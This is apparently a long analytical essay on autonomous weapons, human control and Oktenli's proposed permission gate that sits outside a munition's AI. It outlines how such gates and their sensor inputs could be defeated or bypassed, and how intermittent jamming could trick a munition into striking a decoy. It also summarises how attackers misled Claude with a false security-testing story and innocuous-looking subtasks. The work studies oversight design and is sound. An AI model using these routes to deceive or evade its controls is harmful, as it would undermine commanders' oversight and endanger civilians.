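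A weapon that scores poorly on one or two factors must score highly on the rest. An anti-personnel landmine scores poorly because it can wait for decades and cannot tell a soldier from a child or an animal. It would probably fail unless an army laid it where no civilians go and cleared it afterwards. A modern guided air-to-air missile scores well because it pursues one designated aircraft for a few minutes, within about 100 kilometres of its launch. Cook places a planned American vessel, which could reportedly hunt submarines for up to 90 days without human contact, between the two. He would improve its score with regular check-ins, a smaller patrol area or a narrower list of targets.

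Cook sets no passing score and assigns no weights to his factors, and he admits that states would exploit this imprecision. He replies, fairly, that the existing rule against excessive civilian harm is just as imprecise. A harder problem is that his factors depend on one another. Designers who use good discernment to offset 90 days at sea must assume that the software will still discern well on the 90th day, in waters and traffic for which it was given no description.

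### A bridge that is a target for three hours

In law, an object is a military target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship nearly always meets both conditions, but a road bridge may meet them for only one night, and a time limit can keep a weapon from attacking the bridge after that.

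Suppose that intelligence expects an enemy armoured column to cross a bridge between 02:00 and 05:00, and that only the column makes the bridge a target. A commander launches a munition at 01:30. It may strike this bridge between those hours, at a moment when it detects nobody on foot within the blast radius. Jamming then cuts the link. (Because a person chose the bridge, Directive 3000.09 would class the munition as semi-autonomous. The difficulty would be the same, or worse, if it could choose among several bridges.)

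If no clear moment comes by 05:00, permission ends and the munition aborts. This prevents a strike in the morning, when the bridge carries only local traffic.

But suppose the column turns off at 02:40 to ford the river upstream. Destroying the bridge no longer offers the advantage that justified the attack, yet the munition is still permitted to strike until 05:00. Or suppose a bus full of fleeing villagers stalls on the bridge at 03:10, while the column is still on its way. The bridge remains a military target, but the expected deaths may now be excessive, and the sensor that detects people on foot cannot detect those inside the bus. The time limit can also work against the attacker. If the column is late and arrives at 05:30, the bridge is a target again, but the munition has gone.

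The time limit was a proxy for the column's route, which the commander could not monitor. A better order might allow the strike only when the munition detects armoured vehicles approaching. That would account for the detour, but the lawfulness of the attack would then depend on whether the software can recognise a tank at night and ignore a decoy.

### The objection that approval goes stale

The trouble at the bridge is an instance of a general argument against relying on advance limits:

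1. The law of attack requires people to judge present facts, including whether the target is military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.
2. Those facts can change after launch.
3. A commander without contact cannot take the changes into account.
4. An approval that was sound at launch can therefore be unsound when the weapon strikes.

The first premise depends on when an attack begins, which lawyers dispute, but the objection holds on either view. Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on everything in the area that matches the target profile is in danger. On this view, the commander has made the judgment at the right time, but the attack lasts as long as the weapon keeps searching, and so does the duty to cancel it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Others hold that an attack begins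 each time the weapon detects or selects a target, in which case the law requires a judgment at a moment when nobody is making one.

Defenders of advance limits can reply that the argument against them, if sound, would also condemn older long-range weapons such as the longbow. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, notes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people considered harm terrible but not immoral if circumstances changed while the projectile was in flight and the shooter had acted on the best available knowledge. The Lieber Institute article similarly explains that legal judgment depends on what planners honestly believed, based on the information they could reasonably get. Although this reasoning does not protect the passengers, it is a good defence of a commander who was surprised by the bus. It is a weaker defence if the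 commander knew that the facts would probably change before the strike.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a definition by Johannes Himmelreich that specifies when a commander loses control. A commander controls an outcome if some available order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order. At the bridge, the commander intends to stop the column. The order achieves that only on nights when the column keeps to its route, so the commander controls whether the munition is launched but not whether the strike stops the column.

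The best reply is to keep the duration short and the area small, so that little can change. Suppose that events which would invalidate the approval occur at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one has occurred after *t* hours is:

*1 − e^(−t/10)*

The chance that the approval is out of date is 26 per cent after three hours and about 2.5 per cent after 15 minutes. The chance also grows with the area covered. If the order covers ten such bridges and each changes independently, the chance that at least one approval is out of date after 15 minutes is 22 per cent. The figures are illustrative, but they show why Cook scores time and geography together.

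In practice nobody knows the rate, and the enemy can raise it. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that a crew can drive a mobile radar from empty ground to a spot beside a school while a radar-hunting munition is in the air. Short time limits also make the weapon much less useful. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli radar hunter, can search for up to nine hours because crews choose when to switch their radars on. If it were limited to 15 minutes, it would miss most of those radars.

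Boulanin and colleagues accept that a user may reasonably rely on limits set before launch for targets that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles, if their military status is unlikely to change while the weapon operates. They think a user cannot assume this of a bridge without some real-time control over its surroundings. They conclude that the law seems to require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings. Some of the experts they consulted expect better software to make this supervision unnecessary eventually, while others hold that the law requires a person's judgment however good the software becomes.

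### Appropriate judgment and meaningful control

Two phrases dominate official arguments about how much human involvement is enough. The United States uses the directive's phrase, "appropriate human judgment". Many other states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which requires people to retain real control over attacks. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states backed a joint statement supporting the second phrase in September 2025, and Australia was not among them. British documents use both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control", so little can be inferred from a government's choice of phrase until someone applies it to actual weapons.

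The American standard can be met before launch. Work, whose reading Deveraux adopts, considers it met if the weapon's use is part of a sequence of actions tied directly to a person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack.

Amoroso and Tamburrini want much more from meaningful human control. A person must be able to catch the weapon's errors, must be someone a court could hold responsible, and must make the decisions that affect people's lives. They grade weapons on five levels:

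- **Level 1:** a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **Level 2:** software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- **Level 3:** software selects a target and a person must approve it.
- **Level 4:** software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can veto.
- **Level 5:** software selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions at levels 3 and 4 for particular weapons and uses. Amoroso and Tamburrini exclude level 5 because of the stale-approval problem, even for weapons operating inside limits set before launch, an arrangement they call "boxed autonomy".

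| Weapon and use | Appropriate human judgment | Amoroso and Tamburrini's model |
|---|---|---|
| Missile locked on a target that a person chose | Allowed | Allowed, level 1 |
| Phalanx or Iron Dome against incoming missiles | Allowed | By agreed exception, level 4 |
| Sentry gun in an empty border zone | Possible after senior review | By agreed exception, level 3 |
| Brimstone missile searching a "kill box" | Possible after senior review | Excluded |
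| Harpy NG searching for hours | Possible after senior review | Excluded |

The two standards part over the last two rows, where a person has drawn the box and the weapon picks the target inside it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini call the Brimstone, a British missile, a borderline case. It cannot loiter, so an operator has to be fairly sure that the search box contains a valid target before firing. An early version worked only in this autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force urgently had the missile modified so that a person could mark the target with a laser. The Royal Air Force therefore found autonomy within a box unacceptable in that campaign, but rules of engagement differ from war to war, and those for a tank battle in open desert might have been different.

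Even under this strict model, Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept limits set before launch as the only human control if they were so tight in space and time that each choice of target could reliably be traced to the operator. A salvo fired at one particular line of tanks meets that condition, although each missile picks its own tank. Cook also invokes meaningful human control, but his test could allow a weapon that hunts submarines for weeks, so his position is closer to the Pentagon's than to theirs. None of them says how many minutes or square kilometres would be too many.

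## A permission check at the moment of action, outside the AI

Limits set before launch restrain a munition only if something on board enforces them. The Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, for example, use AI to attack targets once preset conditions are met, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons*. If the software that recognises a target also checks whether the conditions are met, a single error can make both the identification and the check wrong.

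In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Burak Oktenli argues that Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but provides no mechanism to ensure that anyone exercises it before an action completes. He proposes a permission gate, a component separate from the AI that every controlled action must pass through before the weapon carries it out.

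Machines act faster than people can review their actions, so Oktenli wants the weapon to pause before a grave action and abort if permission has not arrived. An enemy can deceive an AI about what it is allowed to do, so he puts the check outside the AI, ideally in hardware the AI does not control. Because some actions put more at stake than others, he wants the check to require more from a person as the target becomes more critical. He also warns that individually harmless steps can add up to harm, but it is less clear which of his remedies addresses this.

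### Pausing and holding fire by default

Oktenli calls the lag in human review an "authority vacuum". He argues that if a weapon attacks by default while a supervisor watches, any attack it finishes before the supervisor could intervene was in practice "taken without authority". The commander is then responsible for the result of a decision they didn't make.

A commander could object that this reasoning would make every artillery shell an unauthorised attack, and that a munition striking within limits set in advance is carrying out an order, just as a shell is. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) takes this view to its conclusion, describing the rule that a person must approve every lethal attack as "effectively dead". It would instead have commanders take responsibility for choosing the drone's program and marking the map. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized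 Command & Control*, also think that approval of a specific strike comes far too late to be the main form of human control.

Oktenli concedes much of this in his later writing. His August article for the Modern War Institute opens with a munition operating inside a "commander-approved engagement envelope", and he treats the software as carrying out logic that people approved before launch. Such a weapon has authority to strike, but it may lack a check, at the moment of the strike, that the conditions attached to that authority still hold.

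This weaker premise is enough to justify a gate. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, adopts it as an axiom for software that acts on someone's behalf. Its *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* calls a permission that nothing evaluates at the moment of action "a recommendation, not a constraint". But the premise does not imply that a person must approve every strike, because a gate can enforce limits a commander set in advance, even without a radio link.

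For high-stakes actions, Oktenli proposes that the system take no action if a time limit passes without a response. He does not say how long the limit should be. The supervisor in the earlier example needed 22 seconds to review a report and answer it. A 10-second limit would abort every strike that needed a review that long, and commanders would soon ask for a looser rule. A five-minute limit would give the supervisor time to think, but the launcher might fire and leave before the supervisor answered.

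The remedy also assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice. That is often true for a munition hunting launchers, because the force can look for the same launcher again tomorrow, but a ship under missile attack has only one chance to defend itself. A missile that appears 25 kilometres away arrives in 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, or 28 seconds at 900. With hypersonic missiles, the time between radar warning and impact can shrink to "mere seconds", according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*.

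A rough calculation shows when holding fire is the better default. Let *p* be the probability that the target is what the software takes it for. Let *L* be the number of deaths to expect if a real target escapes, and *W* the number to expect if the weapon hits something else by mistake. When nobody answers, holding fire costs fewer lives on average if:

*p × L < (1 − p) × W*

Suppose *p* is 0.9 for both weapons. For the launcher, *L* might be 2, since other forces may still catch it, and *W* might be 30, the number of people on a full bus. Holding would result in 1.8 expected deaths and striking in 3. For the ship, *L* might be 100 sailors and *W* 200 airline passengers, so holding would result in 90 expected deaths and firing in 20. These figures are invented, and the law of war involves more than adding up lives, but no single default suits both weapons.

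Oktenli seems to accept this. In August he wrote that a short-range defensive system facing a mass attack needs different rules from a munition near civilians, although he was discussing how a weapon regains a permission it has lost. A navy could also keep the default and give the authorisation in advance. For example, the captain might authorise automatic fire for one hour, in one sector, at objects that fly like missiles, and the gate would accept that order. The gun would hold fire only if the order had lapsed, the order did not cover the object, or a sensor had failed. If a sensor failed while a missile was approaching, a crew might reasonably prefer a gate that lets the gun fire.

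Any general rule would also have to fit weapons already in service. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Commanders facing a faster opponent will resist any added delay. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* says human review in such a contest could be both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage.

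### Putting the check outside the AI

Oktenli's evidence that people can deceive an AI about its permissions comes from a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The attackers told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

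The case shows that a false story can get a model to act against its training. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because the deceivers were the model's own operators. They chose the targets and built the system that ran the model, so they would have controlled any gate inside that system. In a munition, by contrast, the gate is supposed to protect the operator's authority. The enemy usually can't give the munition instructions but can deceive it with a decoy launcher or a counterfeit navigation signal. An outside check therefore helps only if the deceiver controls neither the check nor all of its inputs.

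Suppose the enemy disguises a bus so that the munition's classifier labels it a launcher. A gate that receives only this label will pass the strike. A gate that also reads a heat sensor, which the classifier does not use, may find that the vehicle is full of people and refuse. The separation pays off here because the gate has a second source of evidence. (What a gate can do when all its evidence is false is a question about the limits of such checks in general.)

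Putting the gate on its own chip does not make it independent either. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, offer a way to test independence. They sort a system's components into "trust domains", each under common control, and look for the smallest combinations of domains that could cause a protected action. If one domain can cause it alone, the other components add no protection, however many there are. Applied to a munition, their analysis suggests four ways in which one party could defeat a gate:

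- **Changing its rules:** the same maintenance laptop updates both the AI and the gate.
- **Supplying its inputs:** the gate learns the target's type, the position and the state of the sensors only from the AI.
- **Switching it off:** the AI's computer controls the gate's power, and the firing circuit still works when the gate is dead.
- **Going round it:** a test connector left over from development can trigger the warhead directly.

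This analysis should cover repair and recovery procedures as well as normal operation. Wu and colleagues, who are affiliated with the company Havenlon, examined one of its security protocols. On the normal route, an action needs contributions from five trust domains, but someone who can replace a certificate needs only three. An army that tested only the normal route would overestimate its protection.

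Hardware can close some of these routes. In one possible design, a security chip holds a secret key, the gate uses the chip to sign each permission, and the firing circuit stays disconnected until it receives a valid signature. Corrupted AI software could still propose any strike, but it could not forge the signature. In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, Sharma (2026) proposes hardware-rooted enforcement for AI programs that act on their own in critical infrastructure.

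Oktenli has drawn up designs of this kind. *BLADE-AGENT-HSM* ties an AI agent's authority level, rules, log and tampering record to a security chip, but it exists only as a reference design and an emulator. A companion scheme, *Sensor Attestation and Trust Anchoring (SATA)*, uses such a chip to authenticate sensor readings. SATA assumes the chip is intact and leaves open the problem of attackers with physical access. This gap is serious for munitions because some land unexploded where the enemy can take them apart and study them.

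### Matching the human role to the stakes

Most weapons that offer both in-the-loop and on-the-loop control switch the whole system from one to the other. Oktenli would have the gate set the level of control for each action, based on what the action affects. The weapon could gather more sensor data or change position by itself, because these actions are low-stakes and reversible. A strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit authorisation. The gate would also refer an action to a person whenever trust in the sensor inputs fell or the action did not match the system's own assessment of the situation.

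The premise is hard to dispute, and armed forces already follow a version of it when they require a more senior officer's approval for a strike close to civilians. But the stakes are hard to measure. A gate relies on a map or a sensor to identify a building as a hospital. If doctors moved into a school last week, the gate will classify a strike beside it as routine. The ship's gun has the same problem, because the stakes look low when the object on the radar looks like a missile. If the object is an airliner, the mistake that makes the shot wrong also lowers the level of human control over it.

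"Criticality" is also ambiguous. Soldiers often call a target critical when destroying it would help them most, while Oktenli's example concerns harm to civilians. A launcher about to fire on a city from a hospital car park is critical in both senses. Its military importance is a reason to strike quickly, but the risk to civilians at the hospital is a reason to wait for a person to decide. Before the weapon takes off, a commander would have to decide which meaning the gate uses and at what distance or expected harm the rule changes.

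### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Oktenli warns that an autonomous operation consists of small actions that may each look permissible even though the sequence causes harm. A control that checks actions in isolation, he writes, "cannot see the trajectory". The attackers who misused Claude exploited this weakness. He says that each of his remedies corresponds to one of the problems he identifies, but none of them tracks a sequence. A gate outside the AI can still judge each action in isolation, even if it pauses or weighs the stakes.

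The stakes rule helps when a sequence of actions ends in a step that is plainly grave by itself. A loitering munition's attack always ends in a dive, which the gate can refuse whatever happened earlier. An intrusion into a computer network may have no such step, because every login and file copy can look like ordinary administration until the attackers have what they wanted.

Even for the munition, some harm builds up before the dive. If the gate lets it move up to 500 metres at a time without approval, eight moves can take it 4 kilometres, out of the valley and over the next town. A gate that checks only the distance from the munition's last position allows all eight moves, while one that checks each new position against a fixed boundary stops the move that crosses it. Running totals, such as the number of strikes or the minutes since a person last looked at the screen, catch other kinds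 of build-up.

Harm spread across several weapons is harder to detect. Six munitions might each have permission to destroy a different bridge. Each gate could approve its own strike, even though the six strikes together would cut a town off from food and medical care. To prevent this, each gate would need to receive the others' approvals, and jamming could block that information.

Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, similarly concludes that enforcement at a gate cannot by itself detect when a software agent's behaviour drifts over time. Fernandez's design therefore adds a separate monitor that makes the gate evaluate the action again when it detects drift. Oktenli's proposal needs a similar monitor, or at least fixed boundaries and running totals, to deal with the problem he describes.

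### How the gate reaches a decision

The AI proposes an action, such as a strike on a particular vehicle. A separate permission check then compares a short list of readings with limits that people have set. It does not search for targets or plan attacks, so it stays simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

| Reading | What the gate compares | A pass for the munition over the valley |
|---|---|---|
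| Target class | The label and its certainty against the permitted types | A launcher, with enough certainty |
| Location | The target's position against the permitted area and protected sites | Inside the valley, far from the village |
| Time | The clock against the permitted period, and the age of each reading | Before dusk, with an image under a second old |
| Sensor health | Whether the sensors work and agree with one another | Camera and heat sensor show the same vehicle |
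| Human authorisation | The standing order and, where the stakes require it, a specific approval | The commander's order covers the strike |

Oktenli's August article proposes a separate list of conditions for each class of action: navigating, transmitting, nominating a target, tracking it, recommending an attack and carrying one out. A position reading too poor for a strike might still be good enough for flying home.

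The gate then returns one of four outcomes: act, hand to a human, hold or abort. Oktenli names them without giving the order of the checks. One workable order would be:

1. If the readings show that the action breaks a fixed limit, abort.
2. If a required reading is missing, too old or too uncertain, hold and try to get a better one.
3. If the stakes require a person's approval and none exists, hand the decision to a human and hold until an answer comes.
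4. If the window closes during step 2 or 3, abort.
5. If every check passes, act.

Fernandez explains why a gate should distinguish between holding and aborting, even though both keep the warhead from going off. A gate should abort, or deny the action, if the facts show that the action breaks a rule. It should hold, or halt, if it cannot establish the facts. In Fernandez's example, a software agent requests a money transfer, and the gate tolerates an uncertainty of up to 0.2 for each fact it needs. If the uncertainty about a risk indicator is 0.1, the transfer goes ahead. If it is 0.35, the gate halts and looks for better information. If the amount of money exceeds the limit, the gate denies the transfer however certain the facts are.

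For a weapon, the distinction keeps a target available when a second look could confirm it. Fernandez's gate can wait as long as the information takes to arrive, but a munition's battery is running down, so Oktenli's window has a time limit. A hold or an abort also needs a plan for where the munition will fly and, if it cannot return, where it can come down without its warhead hurting anyone.

### One permission for one action

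A gate's permission can become outdated, just as a commander's approval can, and a weapon could also apply that permission to the wrong target. Oktenli's August article therefore ties permission to the evidence it was based on. If the sensor image, navigation fix, target track, software version or policy changes before the strike, the old permission should not "float forward as if nothing changed".

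*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) shows how this can work for software agents that send emails, issue bills or change databases. When the gate allows an action, it issues a signed permit that expires and contains a digital fingerprint of the exact action, the policy version and a fingerprint of the system's current state. The program that carries out actions is supposed to reject any action without a matching permit. If the gate times out, it refuses or defers the action.

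Fatmi tested the design on one workstation. None of 10,000 attempts to use an old permit for a new action succeeded, nor did any of 50,000 attempts under an outdated policy. The gate took about 2 milliseconds for a typical decision and under 10 milliseconds for 95 per cent of decisions. The check itself therefore need not slow a weapon noticeably, and the delay comes from waiting for people and better evidence.

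In Fatmi's test, 0.07 per cent of attempted actions ran without a valid permit even when no one was deliberately trying to bypass the gate. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test itself introduced. But a gate on a weapon would have to work during faults, and seven unpermitted strikes in every 10,000 attempts would be too many.

Fatmi's method would also have to be changed for use in a munition. A database may stay the same while a manager considers a request, but the view from a moving camera changes constantly. At 25 images a second, the camera takes 500 more images while an operator spends 20 seconds judging a target. If the permit required the state to be identical to the one the operator judged, no human approval would ever be valid.

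The permit must instead depend on the facts that made the strike acceptable. It might be valid for 60 seconds and only for the same launcher, provided that the launcher stays within 50 metres of where it stood when the strike was approved and no new people come within range of the blast. Someone has to set these limits tightly enough that a bus pulling up beside the launcher cancels the permit, but loosely enough that the munition can use the permit before it lapses.

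Fernandez proposes leaving no interval between the check and the action, so that nothing can change in between. Software can often do this, but a munition that dives for 8 seconds cannot, so its gate has to repeat the check during the dive until the last moment the munition can still pull out.

### A munition near a hospital

Suppose the village in the valley has a hospital, and the commander has drawn two rings around it. Within 300 metres of the hospital, the munition may not strike at all. Between 300 metres and one kilometre, a person must approve each strike. Beyond one kilometre, the munition may attack launchers by itself until dusk.

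At 14:05 the munition's heat sensor picks up something to the east, and the AI proposes to fly 600 metres closer. The move stays inside the valley, puts little at risk and is easy to reverse, so the gate returns *act*.

Two minutes later, the camera shows a launcher 700 metres from the hospital, and the AI proposes a strike. The target class and the time are within limits, and both sensors agree. But the launcher is in the outer ring, and nobody has approved an attack on it. The gate returns *hand to a human*, sends the operator the image and the distance to the hospital, and gives the operator 90 seconds to respond while the munition circles.

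The operator approves the strike after 40 seconds. Before the munition lines up its dive, smoke hides the launcher from the camera, and the heat sensor now shows two warm vehicles instead of one. No reading shows that the strike breaks a limit, but the gate can no longer match either vehicle to the approved one, so it returns *hold*.

After another 30 seconds the smoke clears, and the launcher has moved to within 250 metres of the hospital. No approval counts inside the inner ring, so the gate returns *abort*. The munition stops the attack and resumes its search. The operator's approval ends with the attack, so the operator has to decide again if the launcher returns to its old position.

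If jamming had cut the link before the request went out, nobody would have seen the request, and the gate would have waited 90 seconds and then aborted the attack. That would protect the patients if the software had mistaken an ambulance for a launcher, but it would also spare a real launcher, which might go on to kill people elsewhere. An enemy who worked out the rule could park launchers near hospitals and jam the area around them. The law of war forbids using a hospital as a shield, but the gate cannot stop the enemy from doing it. The commander who drew the rings has to decide whether the protection is worth these risks.

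Every decision goes into a log. For the strike request, the log would record the proposal, each reading, the operator's answer, the outcome and the times. According to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), also by Oktenli, a good record can show investigators when the sensors agreed, what probability the system assigned to its judgment, and whether that judgment fluctuated before it settled. It cannot show whether the sensor data was true, so an enemy who slowly corrupts the data over weeks will leave a log that looks orderly.

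A munition that hits its target destroys its own log, so it would have to transmit the record before impact, and jamming can prevent that. Investigators could therefore lack the records they would most need, those of strikes made without contact with an operator.

### Older locks, governors and monitors

In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that keep a crew from arming a weapon until higher authority releases the code. The lock is separate from the people and equipment that would deliver the weapon. But once the crew has unlocked the weapon, the lock does not limit where they send it, whereas a gate like Oktenli's would check each strike.

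In the late 2000s the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. It would sit between the weapon and the software that proposes lethal actions, and would block proposals that broke the law of war or the rules of engagement. The governor is the closest precursor of Oktenli's permission gate, but its task was more ambitious because it was meant to apply the law itself, while the gate only has to check conditions that people, including lawyers, settled beforehand.

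Musandu (2014) opposed giving armed robots a governor of this kind, which Arkin himself called a bottleneck, because speed decides fights. Musandu also feared that a limited set of rules would block many lawful attacks, an objection that applies equally to Oktenli's gate. In Musandu's alternative, the weapon would generate a new time-stamped key every time it sensed a target, even the same target, and would fire only if the key matched a permitted rule. If a key matched conflicting rules, the weapon would wait for a new key. This resembles tying each permission to one state of evidence, but the weapon would make the keys from its own sensor data, so they would provide no independent check on its perception.

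Safety engineers developed a related design called Simplex. A fast but poorly verified controller runs the machine, and a monitor switches control to a simpler, well-tested one before the machine leaves its safe range. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites Simplex as a forerunner of its governance layer for robots. Simplex works well for quantities that instruments can measure directly, such as speed and altitude, but a weapon's gate also depends on what a vehicle is and who is near it, which they can't measure directly.

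### Tests on robots and in simulation

Qin and colleagues tested their layer in 1,000 randomised simulated trials. It intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions, and other methods that filter actions beforehand did equally well. When conditions drifted during execution, the layer detected 61.3 per cent of violations, while the five alternatives detected none. This result supports continuing the checks throughout a munition's dive. The robot still continued unsafely in 22.2 per cent of cases with the layer, compared with 100 per cent without it.

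*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) describes a system that gives machines graded permissions, including levels for observing, suggesting, planning and executing. The system was tested in 10,000 simulated runs of a factory cell with three robot arms, using measurements of how real arms lose accuracy. It detected 99.6 per cent of anomalies, against 2.1 per cent for a system that treated one robot at a time. Unlike a battlefield, however, a factory floor changes little from day to day and has no adversary trying to fool the sensors.

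Oktenli has built software versions of his system. *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (2026) calculates an authority level between 0 and 1 from the operator's quality, confidence in the context, the threat in the environment and trust in the sensors. The calculation multiplies by sensor trust, so if that trust falls to zero, authority does too. *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (2026) tests a drone version in a web browser, with simulated jamming and false navigation signals. Changes of authority took about 150 milliseconds by the simulation's clock, which does not establish how long they would take on real hardware.

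The most favourable results come from *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research pitch to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It reports 350 simulated runs in which his system took unsafe actions 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 18.7 per cent for Simplex switching and 42.3 per cent for a simple on-off threshold. Oktenli has an interest in the outcome because he designed the system, ran the comparison and holds four provisional patents on the approach.

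He proposed to repeat the comparison on a small wheeled rover built from $484 worth of parts. In that test, an unsafe action would be a command that exceeds the speed or turning rate permitted at the rover's current level of authority. A perfect score would show that the rover slows down when its sensors fail, but not that a munition can avoid attacking the wrong target. None of the 2026 tests of gates for software agents, robots or simulated drones involved a weapon.

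## How a weapon loses and regains permission to fire

On a real battlefield, a gate's output would change from one second to the next as jamming, smoke and decoys come and go. Oktenli's August article for the Modern War Institute focuses on the moment when conditions improve. Every autonomous weapon has a permission state, which is the set of actions its software may currently carry out without new human input. Oktenli argues that an enemy can attack this state as well as the sensors.

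Suppose the munition over the valley loses its radio link, its satellite position becomes unreliable and smoke blurs the camera image. The gate correctly withdraws permission to strike. After 30 seconds of bad data, one good position fix arrives, or the camera tracks a vehicle steadily for a few seconds. If the software uses the same threshold for restoring permission as for withdrawing it, either event can restore full permission.

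An enemy can gain by letting a weapon regain its permission to fire. Suppose the enemy has put a decoy launcher at one end of the valley and a real one at the other. A jamming crew that can follow the munition's flight path jams it whenever it nears the real launcher and stops when it nears the decoy. The gate follows its rule each time, and the munition uses its only warhead on the decoy. Oktenli adds that intermittent jamming can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate.

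Permission can also come and go without any such plan when a reading hovers around the threshold. Oktenli calls this "permission flapping". If the munition's gate repeats its check throughout the dive, flapping will mostly abort attacks, because any loss of permission before the last moment to pull out ends the dive. A gun is more likely to fire during flapping, because it needs permission for only a fraction of a second.

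### Quick to lose, slow to regain

Oktenli's rule is "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Engineers use a similar principle, hysteresis, in thermostats. A heater that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21 does not keep switching on and off around 20. For a weapon, hysteresis means that the threshold for regaining a permission is higher than the one for losing it.

Under this rule, the weapon loses a permission as soon as one mandatory condition fails. To regain it, the weapon needs evidence that has stayed good for some time, confirmation from an independent source, new input from the operator, or a combination of these. Oktenli leaves the amount of evidence to be set for each weapon and mission.

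The rule builds on two features of Oktenli's gate: each kind of action has its own list of conditions, and a permission lapses when the evidence for it changes. Developers would also set separate conditions for losing and regaining each permission, and lawyers and commanders could examine all the conditions before the weapon enters service.

The last part of Oktenli's proposal concerns testing. Testers already check whether jamming or a decoy fools the software that recognises targets. Oktenli also wants them to plot the permission state over time while they attack the weapon, to see whether permission shrinks when it should, returns too early or switches back and forth under pulsed interference. A Pentagon manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, already calls for electronic attack, deceptive inputs and the study of degraded states but, by Oktenli's account,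 does not yet make the permission state a standard measurement. In one simple test, testers could jam the munition for five seconds out of every six and record whether it regains permission to strike during the gaps.

Oktenli considers his rule compatible with Directive 3000.09, including its requirement to stop or ask the operator. But on a strict reading, the directive is more demanding than his rule, because a munition that has paused an engagement could resume it only after hearing from the operator, however good its sensor readings are. The munition could also end the engagement, wait for its readings to improve and start a new engagement against the same launcher. A recovery rule would matter most in that case, because the directive has no specific rule for it.

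### How several sensors produce one trust score

In Oktenli's technical work, recovery depends on a trust score between 0 and 1, which his *Sensor Attestation and Trust Anchoring (SATA)* module calculates from a sliding window of recent sensor records. In his pitch to DARPA, he identifies the method for combining the sensors as Dempster-Shafer fusion, which adds up evidence and lets each source assign part of its weight to "don't know".

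Suppose two sensors are used to check whether the munition's position is sound. Data from the satellite receiver supports "sound" with a weight of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 unassigned. Data from a camera that matches the ground against a map supports "sound" with a weight of 0.6 and leaves 0.4 unassigned. Multiplying the unassigned weights gives 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the combined weight on "sound" is 0.92.

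Now suppose the camera disagrees, with 0.7 on "false" and 0.3 undecided. The contradictory part, where the receiver supports "sound" and the camera supports "false", is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The standard rule discards this part and rescales the remaining 0.44, which gives about 0.55 for "sound", 0.32 for "false" and 0.14 undecided. The discarded 0.56 is much more alarming than the mediocre but perhaps usable score of 0.55. Oktenli treats high conflict as a sign that someone may be deceiving the sensors.

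He prefers this method to Bayesian statistics because a Bayesian calculation needs a starting probability that the enemy is sending false signals, and nobody knows that probability. The method still requires someone to judge how much weight to give each sensor and how much to leave undecided.

The standard rule also assumes that the sources are independent. If two satellite receivers accept the same counterfeit signal and each assigns 0.8 to "sound", the combined figure rises to 0.96, so confidence in the munition's position increases even though both receivers have been deceived. Corroboration therefore has to come from a sensor that works differently, such as the camera.

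Oktenli adds his own safeguards on the project page for his small test vehicle, the *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*. He describes a trust score that falls fast when sensors disagree and recovers slowly when they agree again. A sensor that contradicts all the others brings an immediate penalty, however reliable it has been, and a single sensor can veto. The veto protects against a deception that only one sensor detects, but it may also let an enemy who can disturb one sensor take away the weapon's permission to fire.

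### From trust to authority

The formula in HMAA, Oktenli's module for calculating authority, multiplies four factors:

*authority = base × gate(trust) × damping(change in trust) × trust*

Oktenli's DARPA pitch gives this formula without defining the gate and damping functions. Judging by their inputs, the gate depends on the level of trust and the damping on how much trust has just changed. The exact piecewise definitions are in his technical report, *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture*. The base presumably combines that report's other three inputs, which describe the operator, the context and the threat. An automated summary attached to Oktenli's post *Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture for autonomous systems* (2026) mentions an exponent that makes the credential requirements for operators stricter as sensor trust falls.

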